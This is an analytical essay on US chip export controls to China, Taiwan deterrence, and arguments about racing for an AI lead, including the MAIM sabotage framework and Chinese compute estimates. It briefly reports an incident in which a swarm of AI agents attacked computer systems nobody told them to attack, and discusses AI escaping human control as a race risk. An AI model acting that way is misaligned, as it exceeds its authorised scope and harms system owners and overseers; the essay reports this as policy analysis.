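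Selling chips to China helps deter an attack only if China expects to lose them by attacking. If it is sure that sales would continue, it attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 0.35, the same threshold as if it had never had the chips. If it sees an even chance of a cut-off, the threshold rises to 0.425. Selling chips without a believable threat to stop could therefore be the worst choice, since China's forces would have better AI and its leaders would be no more cautious.

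### Three policies compared

The United States can sell chips but withhold the machines that make them, withhold both, or sell both. In the table, Chinese factories with imported machines eventually supply 10 of the 15 in value that foreign chips provided, so China would lose only the other 5 in a war. The table is also based on the assumption that China believes the threat of a wartime cut-off.

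| Policy | Chance of winning above which China attacks | Effect on China's military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sell chips, withhold machines | 0.50 | Stronger, but reliant on imports |
| Withhold both | 0.35 | Weaker, at least for some years |
| Sell both | 0.50 at first, later 0.40 | Stronger, and less and less reliant on imports |

The first policy is best for deterrence as long as the stronger AI adds less than 15 points to China's chance of winning. The technology analyst Ben Thompson proposes an unusually pure version of this policy in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (Stratechery, February 2025). He would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei have its chips made at TSMC, while closing the gaps in the equipment controls. China would then depend on Taiwan again and have more to lose by attacking it. Thompson admits that this would "unleash China in terms of AI".

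The Trump administration has defended a more cautious version. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software built around them, as Rabello reported in *Lutnick* (2025). He described the chips on offer as America's "fourth best". Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains that if the export limit never moves, Huawei will take over the Chinese market as soon as it can match the best chip Nvidia may sell there, so officials would let the limit rise as Chinese chips improve. After new limits on remote access in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

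The argument for keeping China dependent on foreign chips is mainly about who wins the Chinese chip market. It supports deterrence only if Washington would give up that market after an attack.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, has argued for both sides of this debate. In July 2025 he objected to selling the H20 because it was far better than anything China could make in quantity (House Select Committee on the CCP (2025)). Five weeks later he proposed selling China chips only slightly better than its best, while holding its total compute to 10% of America's (House Select Committee on the CCP (2025)). That would limit the military risk, but China would lose little if it were cut off from chips barely better than its own, so most of the leverage would come from quantity. He cites a forecast that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025,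 when American companies were deploying about 14 million.

The Biden administration chose to withhold both, and the chip measures in the defence bill would write much of that policy into law. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions*, a group that included former security officials also urged Lutnick to keep the H20 ban. For people who see AI itself as the strategic prize, losing some leverage is acceptable.

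Few people want to sell China everything. Paul Triolo comes closest among these writers, but even he favours some controls on both chips and equipment in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. He wants them to be narrower, with limits that move as the industry advances. He argues that broad controls have hurt American toolmakers, sped up China's shift to domestic suppliers and reduced America's leverage. Selling machines preserves some leverage because a factory full of imported equipment still needs foreign parts and engineers, but it also helps China learn to do without them.

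### How dependent China will let itself become

The addiction strategy works only if China is willing to depend on American chips. On ChinaTalk's August 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY POD*, the historian Chris Miller asked how addicted China was willing to become and whether America could ever use the addiction as leverage. Lennart Heim of RAND said that Chinese cloud companies were buying Huawei chips alongside Nvidia's because they did not know when Washington would cut them off.

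Beijing has since answered part of Miller's question. Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark insulting, and the authorities then told technology companies to halt H20 orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, ABC News reports. But Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and in November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said there were no current plans for further shipments.

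A government that turns away chips its own companies want probably sees little value in them, or thinks that relying on them would do it more harm than good. Either way, selling more H200s would give Washington less leverage than the number of chips implies. Beijing's refusal also suggests that it would lose less from a ban than Thompson fears.

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, doubts that chips matter much to a decision to go to war. He guesses they would be about the twelfth thing on a Chinese leader's mind, after questions like whether the army would work as intended and whether America would fight. Heim accepts Thompson's argument only "on the margin". If Schneider and Heim are right, access to AI chips is worth perhaps 1 or 2 in the inequality, which weakens both the case for selling them as a deterrent and the objection that withholding them provokes war.

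### Taiwan's silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan believe that the island's chip industry already protects it, an idea they call the "silicon shield". Asia Times describes two ways it might work. China gets about a third of its chips from Taiwan, so an invasion would damage China's own economy. Other countries also need Taiwan's chips, which gives them a reason to oppose an attack and the United States a reason to fight.

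The first effect would occur even if nobody carried out a threat. Chip factories need steady power, foreign supplies and thousands of skilled workers, so a war would stop production even without sanctions. US controls have weakened this effect for AI chips because they bar TSMC from making those chips for Chinese customers. But Miller points out that most of the advanced chips China buys from Taiwan go into phones and personal computers, which the controls mostly don't restrict.

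Pottinger doubts that the shield influences Beijing much. Some Chinese nationalists even see Taiwan's chip factories as a reason to invade, because they think China could seize them and keep them running. He thinks they are mistaken, since even undamaged factories would lack the engineers, chemicals and software updates that come from America, Japan and elsewhere. Mark Liu, a former chairman of TSMC, made the same point when he said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". According to War on the Rocks, ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. But the shield works only if Chinese leaders understand all this, and Pottinger concludes that they do not yet fear it.

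Taiwan's importance also encourages everyone else to find other suppliers, as Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) observes. In January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that closer ties between companies could strengthen the shield. But American factories would also give the United States a supply of chips that a war in Taiwan would not cut off. Washington could then withhold those chips from China more easily, but would have less reason to fight for the island.

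### Threatening to destroy the factories

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed turning the silicon shield into an explicit threat. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. If China invaded, Taiwan would destroy TSMC's factories, possibly through an automatic mechanism that would leave no time to reconsider. The United States and its allies would take in the engineers and impose a chip embargo prepared in advance. Taiwan could also threaten China's own chip factories with missiles.

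They turned to punishment because they thought denial was failing. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that the People's Liberation Army aimed to take Taiwan in 14 hours and expected America and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. This claim comes from one unnamed source, and the goal is very ambitious. In most runs of the later war game by Cancian and his colleagues, China failed to take the island.

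Under the proposal, the United States would also state clearly that it does not plan to support Taiwanese independence. This assurance is meant to reduce what McKinney and Harris call China's "cost of restraint", which rises when peace looks worse to China, so a high cost of restraint corresponds to a low S. Destroying the factories would make Taiwan less valuable to China and raise the cost of taking it, while the assurance would keep peace tolerable.

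The threat is hard to believe, as McKinney and Harris acknowledge. Taiwan would have to wreck its most important industry just as it faced occupation. An automatic trigger would make the threat more believable, but it could go off by mistake, and it might never go off in a blockade. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario with no invasion to set off the explosives, in which China disrupts Taiwan's trade until TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, then offers to buy 51% of the company and protect traffic to the island.

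Critics in The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* also object that Taiwan needs chips to build the missiles it would fire at the invaders. They think demolishing the factories could hurt Taiwan more than China, and that a chip embargo would be a simpler way to deny China the technology. Demolition might not add much to the deterrent. If Pottinger is right that the factories would hardly work after an invasion, blowing them up would mostly destroy what China could not have used, though it would slow a later recovery.

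Elbridge Colby, whom Trump nominated as under secretary of defence for policy, had called destroying TSMC imperative if China tried to seize it, and did not think the job should be left to the Taiwanese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*. The threat is more believable from America than from Taiwan, because America would not be destroying its own factories. But it is unlikely to reassure Taiwan, whose willingness to fight matters so much to its defence.

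### Whether Beijing would believe in sanctions

A war would by itself interrupt chip supplies from Taiwan. Sanctions would have to stop other supplies, including memory from South Korea, chips from TSMC's American factories, and parts for the foreign machines already in China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) recommends organising and announcing sanctions before a crisis. It suggests that Chinese leaders who doubt America would fight may find economic threats easier to believe. They may also conclude that the two economies are too closely tied for America to carry out those threats.

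RAND's *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency* found that if governments had good evidence that China would invade within three to six months, the United States might impose sanctions in advance, but its allies would be highly unlikely to join without strong American pressure. Australia would consider such measures only if its own security were in grave danger, according to the Taipei Times. Governments find it politically easier to punish an invasion after it happens, as the response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine showed. ECFR's *Hard, fast, and where it hurts* argues that European threats could help persuade Beijing that a war would cost more than it has already allowed for.

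Sanctions are better at preventing a war than at ending one. CSIS's *Sunk Costs* argues that early sanctions, if harsher than expected, might disrupt Beijing's plans and convince it that the West would fight. Once the war had begun, Xi would probably see failure to win as the greatest threat to his power, and would be unlikely to stop for the sake of trade.

A chip embargo would also be slow to take effect. The chips China has already installed would keep working for years, and China could bring in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong on the first day of a war. The embargo would deter a leader who expected to win in a month only if that leader worried about shortages several years later and believed the embargo would last that long.

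American policy gives him reasons to think either way. Since 2022 the United States has given up billions of dollars in chip sales, so it is clearly willing to accept some losses. But it has also reversed itself on the H20 and the H200 and taken a share of the H200 proceeds. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises both recent administrations for treating chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* (Messingschlager, 2026) argues that Washington's deal-making makes its threats of punishment less predictable, and reports that Beijing is preparing for sanctions. If the United States trades access to chips for other concessions in peacetime, Chinese leaders may expect to regain that access after a war by offering concessions.

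China's drive for self-sufficiency weakens the threat further. In 2014 the government set a goal of meeting 70% of the country's chip demand from its own factories by 2025, and Pottinger cites plans for about $310 billion in support, six times what Congress set aside for American chipmaking in 2022. China wanted its own industry long before the current controls, so selling it more chips would not make it abandon that goal, though the controls and threats have made the goal more urgent. Thompson predicted in 2018, when Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, that China would respond by investing more heavily in its own components.

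Economic deterrence works only if Beijing knows about the threat, but knowing about it gives Beijing a reason to stop needing foreign chips, a problem that tanks and sea mines do not have. Pottinger's answer is to withhold the machines and parts China would need to replace foreign chips quickly. Even if this only delays China, its leaders would have a reason to put off a war until they were less vulnerable, and a postponed war may never happen. But dependence on AI chips can deter China only while it is buying them, and by late 2026 Beijing was restricting imports and Congress was moving to restrict sales.

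## The argument that a lasting lead in AI would keep the peace

Some supporters of the controls care more about which country has the best AI than about any particular weapon or war. They expect AI to decide the balance of power between states soon, and think the United States and its allies will be safest if they get well ahead of China and stay there. They propose to slow China down mainly by withholding chips.

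### From Sullivan to Amodei

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the policy in a speech at a technology summit on 16 September 2022, as Boston Global Forum (2022) reported. He said the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The first broad controls on AI chips followed three weeks later. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which opposes the controls, describes the speech as setting the stage for two years of measures against Chinese companies.

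Sullivan intended the lead to be only one part of keeping the peace. He has since told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration planned to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to stop the competition from turning into conflict.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the fullest argument that a lead would bring peace. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the contest and accepting the same offer. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal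 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Three months later DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei (2025) disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Excerpts in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* show that he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips. If China could get that many chips, he argued, there would be two leading powers. He did not think they would stay balanced. *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his reasons, which were that China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and already had a larger industrial base. If China could not get the chips, he expected the United States and its allies to lead alone, at least for a while. Because AI can help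 build better AI, he argued, their temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*.

By 2026 the lead had a second purpose, to allow more time for safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls, together with action against the copying of American models, might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In a closer race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow down. He was worried by how fast AI had begun to improve itself, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026)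 rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wanted the United States to work with China on safety and keep the export controls.

Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and other Chinese developers that the controls hold back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic has also given up some revenue by refusing to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, a policy Chhabra (2025) described in Senate testimony for the company. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has the opposite commercial interest, so neither man's position is strong evidence for or against the controls.

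### What has to be true

The argument holds only if very powerful AI arrives soon, the first state to build it gains a great deal from it, and other states are held back mainly by a lack of chips. The leader must also use its lead to defend itself and its allies, and not to dominate everyone else.

The forecast that powerful AI would come soon has held up well. Amodei reported in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government that had such a model before its rivals could have used it to break into their systems.

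It is less certain that being first brings a lasting advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They suggest that the advantage may depend on the size of the gap. If AI improves through many levels, a state at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large gap is also hard to keep, because a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation) or steal the leader's model. Most experts place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where only the top level can stop the best-equipped state hackers.

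Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the lead would be in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while another has more robots, more factories and better drones. A country with a better model still needs minerals and factories to make drones. Anthropic partly agrees, since it lists adoption of AI across the economy as a separate front of the competition and says that calling the competition a "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. But it also claims that an army could field a model's new abilities in weeks, which is plausible mainly for hacking.

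The best reply is that AI could widen a small gap very quickly by doing AI research itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that each work 100 times as fast as a human. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a one-year lead would equal ten years of development at the old pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that such fast progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. Bauschard finds the same tension in Amodei's September essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China.

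Chips are the part of the argument that bears most directly on export controls. Chhabra called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic accepts that better algorithms matter, but points out that researchers find them by running experiments, which also take compute. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. Distillation and theft weaken the link between compute and capability, because a follower that copies a finished model avoids much of the cost of developing it. Even a perfect chip embargo would therefore preserve the lead only if American companies also had much better security.

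The historical evidence is mixed on whether a leader would use its advantage only for defence. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. But its monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb a year later. Democracies can also be tempted to use an advantage while they have it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wanted democracies to avoid uses of AI that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, such as mass surveillance of their own people, but this limit would protect Americans more than it would reassure China.

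### Whether superiority is deterrence

Deterrence normally requires assurances as well as threats. A state with an overwhelming lead could keep its rival from attacking without promising it anything, because the threat alone would be enough. Assurances would still greatly affect how the rival lives afterwards.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority. Under "subnuclear dominance", the leader could win almost any conventional conflict, but its rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Under a "strategic monopoly", the leader could also prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps by finding every missile launcher and submarine or by shooting down the missiles. In the earlier inequality, China attacks Taiwan if pV − C is greater than S. With V at 100 and C at 40 as before, the two degrees might look like this:

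| American position | China's chance of winning (p) | Value of attacking | Value of peace (S) | What China does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | 0.60 | 20 | 10 | Attacks |
| Subnuclear dominance | 0.30 | −10 | 5 | Stays at peace |
| Strategic monopoly | 0.05 | −35 | −25 | Stays at peace |

China stays at peace in the last two cases, but for different reasons. Under subnuclear dominance, peace is still worth something to China because its nuclear weapons protect it from the worst the United States could do. Under a strategic monopoly, peace is very bad for China and war is only slightly worse, so China would have to accept almost any demand, whether or not it had ever planned to attack anyone. Supporters can fairly call both outcomes peace, but a strategic monopoly is closer to disarming an enemy than to deterring one, because it works by taking away China's means of resisting.

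Subnuclear dominance is therefore the better outcome, and a promise to stop there would be valuable but hard to believe. Software that can find mobile launchers on Taiwan's side of the strait can probably be adapted to find China's nuclear launchers, and the goal of "as large of a lead as possible" has no stopping point. Chinese leaders have to consider where the lead is heading as well as its current size. If they expect it to end in a strategic monopoly, they have a motive to act before then.

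Amodei's 2024 proposal included an incentive for China, since adversaries that gave up competing would share in AI's benefits. But they would have to give up first and then depend on the generosity of a much stronger coalition. The United States made the Soviet Union a somewhat similar offer in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They also note that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other.

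### Deterring the attempt to get ahead

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from that mutual vulnerability and nearly reverses Sullivan's doctrine. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", because a state close to superintelligence endangers the others whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. They expect that the other states will therefore try to stop the project.

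They would have several ways of doing so, which the three authors arrange from mildest to most severe:

1. Spying on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data centre or the power plant that supplies it.
4. Missile strikes on the data centre.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

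A developer could not easily protect itself. Data centres above ground cannot survive hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still reach it. A state that understands this should expect a bid for dominance to fail, and so should not make one. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

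*Superintelligence Strategy* supports chip controls for a different purpose, mainly to keep powerful AI from terrorists and small rogue states, which threats of sabotage may not deter. It would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, with a licence for every sale, inspections, and chips that report their location and shut down if someone moves them to a forbidden country. The paper also rejects selling chips freely to anyone who can pay, including China. But mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the form of deterrence it proposes, depends on each power being able to see and disable the other's most dangerous projects, not on China being short of chips.

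Most critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone would recognise a nuclear attack. AI development has no equally obvious moment at which a rival should act. MAIM also deters by denial, whereas mutual assured destruction deters by punishment. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project is finished, when the evidence is still uncertain.

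That makes good intelligence essential. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might miss the advance that gives its rival dominance, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack it. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), states have to detect and stop a dangerous project faster than a rival can secretly complete one. If a secret project takes six months and rivals need eight to notice and respond, deterrence fails. Advances in algorithms would make the secret project shorter and easier to hide.

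Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better security could make the system more dangerous. If AI becomes good at repairing software flaws and catching spies, cyberattacks and covert sabotage may stop working, leaving missiles as the only option. MAIM also restrains the two governments only if both believe in it. A leader who does not expect an attack will go ahead with the project, and the rival must then either carry out the threat or back down.

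The original strategy already addresses some of these criticisms. It calls for governments to tell each other in advance how they would respond at each stage, to build data centres far from cities, and to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they rely less on spying. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets. The strategy also acknowledges that the standoff should not last for decades. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because none would let a rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. On this view, states can only choose whether sabotage is governed by agreed rules.

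This reply is convincing that states may well want to stop each other, but less convincing that the threats that naturally follow would work. The inspections that would make MAIM safer also require much of the cooperation that MAIM was meant to do without.

Several RAND researchers would rather make a breakthrough less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive attack. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) argues that it is dangerous to believe the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that belief drives an all-out race. It proposes making a country better able to withstand a rival's success, much as hardened silos helped missiles survive an attack in the Cold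 War. If a country can survive coming second, both sides have less reason to race or to sabotage each other.

### When a lead makes the leader careful

A simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives some support to Amodei's newer claim that a lead allows time for safety. Each team in the model has a skill level and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its care. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with a probability equal to that team's care and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

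A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 values a rival's safe success as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 thinks it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses care s. If the follower lets it win, the follower can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower has to cut its own care to just below s − Δ, and can then expect about s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The most care the leader can take without tempting the follower to overtake is therefore

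**s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1**

The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

A larger lead makes the leader more careful, up to the point where it takes every precaution. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues, using a later model, also found closely matched competitors especially dangerous. But enmity matters as much as the lead. If controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and China's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would stay at 60%.

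In the model, only the lead over the nearest competitor matters. Anthropic's nearest competitors are American companies such as OpenAI, and keeping chips from China does not widen the gap between them. Amodei recognises this in his September plan, which asks companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Without that coordination, American companies could use up a lead over China by racing each other.

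The model also leaves out sabotage, agreements and war between the teams, and its leading team fears a disaster and knows how large its lead is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more information about rivals' abilities tends to increase the danger, because teams that know the race is close take less care. Under MAIM, more information makes everyone safer, because it prevents mistaken attacks. Both could be true, since inspections might reduce the risk of war but also increase the pressure to hurry unless they came with limits on what each side could build.

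Using the lead to make AI safer also conflicts with using it to deter. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. If Chinese developers are a year behind, American companies can take up to a year for extra safety work, but using the full year would leave them no lead with which to deter anyone. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's advantage is its much larger stock of compute rather than a few months of research, and that slowing down would not use it up. As AI takes over more of the work, extra compute would provide more AI researchers and, if necessary, more AI for the armed forces. If he is right, chip controls would let the United States slow down without giving up its advantage, so they would serve as insurance for a country that is holding back rather than as a means of winning.

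### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that racing to AGI is against a state's own interests, even if the state is likely to win. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then change them in two steps. The table shows one state's payoffs.

| Outcome | Supporters' view | After counting the risks of a race | After also doubting the prize |
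|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the supporters' view this is a prisoner's dilemma, so racing is each state's best choice whatever the other does.

The first change reflects the dangers of a race between two states. These include AI that escapes control, misuse by whoever does control it, preventive war, smaller disruptions that build up until society breaks down, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical work on making AI follow its designers' intentions directly addresses only the danger of AI escaping control. Racing also leaves less time for that work, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. The second change reflects doubts about whether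 the winner would get a decisive advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the narrow sense that racing is not always strictly better. With the final payoffs, if its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a state that took its rival's behaviour as fixed would still race.

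Their case therefore also depends on holding back making the rival less likely to race. They say the numbers only rank the outcomes, but taking them literally gives an idea of how much less likely. If the rival is 90% likely to race against a racing opponent, racing is worth 1.2 on average. Holding back is worth more only if it lowers the rival's chance of racing to below 60%. In general, restraint has to cut that chance by more than a third. It might do so if combined with inspections and penalties for cheating, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also recommend. American restraint alone seems less likely to have so large an effect on Beijing.

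They also argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet in a race to AGI, partly because anyone could download many of the leading models. That evidence has weakened, since Anthropic reports that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models private.

Export controls are hard to classify in this debate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a racing state has two priorities: to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its competitors. Amodei now rejects the first and keeps the second. An American government that followed his advice would not be racing in the full sense, but Beijing would experience the chip controls much as it would if Washington were racing.

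### Race talk and regulation

Critics also object that companies and politicians use talk of a race to argue against regulation at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to stay ahead. In a 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May of that year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said America would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban did not become law. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI also used the race with China to argue against rules on training AI with copyrighted material.

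Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, thinks giving up safety rules for speed would fail even as a security policy. It makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies considerably, and a faster, less regulated industry makes the country safer. He disputes all three claims. He notes that the gap between American and Chinese models on one measure shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, which suggests that a country could give up its safety rules for an advantage that lasts only a year or so.

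The charge does not fit every supporter of chip controls. Amodei cites the rivalry with China to argue for the controls, but he also wants mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for American companies, including his own. Anthropic expects governments to regulate more readily when they are not afraid of falling behind. If Anthropic is right, chip controls and safety rules support each other, and a politician who wants the controls but opposes the rules gives up one of the main benefits of a lead.

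Anthropic's reasoning works only if governments eventually accept that the lead is large enough to allow safety measures. A company that dislikes regulation can always say that China is catching up, and outsiders often cannot check. People could cite the same 12-month lead as a reason to adopt new safety rules or as a warning that only 12 months remain. Governments could reduce this problem by deciding in advance how large a lead each safety measure requires, and by having someone other than the AI companies measure the lead.

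## Whether the controls hold back China's AI

All three deterrence arguments depend on the controls changing what China can do. The right test is to compare China today with a China that could have bought chips freely since 2022, but people on both sides often use easier comparisons. The fact that China has far less compute than the United States doesn't by itself show that the controls work, because American companies would probably outspend Chinese ones without them. Chinese models are much better than they were in 2022, but they might have improved even more with more chips.

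Nobody can observe how much compute China would have without export controls. Analysts have to estimate it from what China buys, makes, smuggles and rents, and from what its developers do with the chips they get.

### Compute in each country

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that came before the H200 and calculates at the same speed. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

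Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, while Google alone owned about 25%. The Chinese figure includes legally imported and Chinese-made chips but excludes smuggled and rented ones.

Some of this gap would exist without any controls. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they have less to spend. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and a few other restricted places had been bringing in 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue, which is the best guide to what Chinese firms might have bought without controls. American spending has grown enormously since then, so 10 to 20% is a more cautious guess for what that share would be today.

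### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce about 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei will supply less than 4% as much compute.

High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is the tightest limit. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of it before the United States restricted exports in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips this year will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

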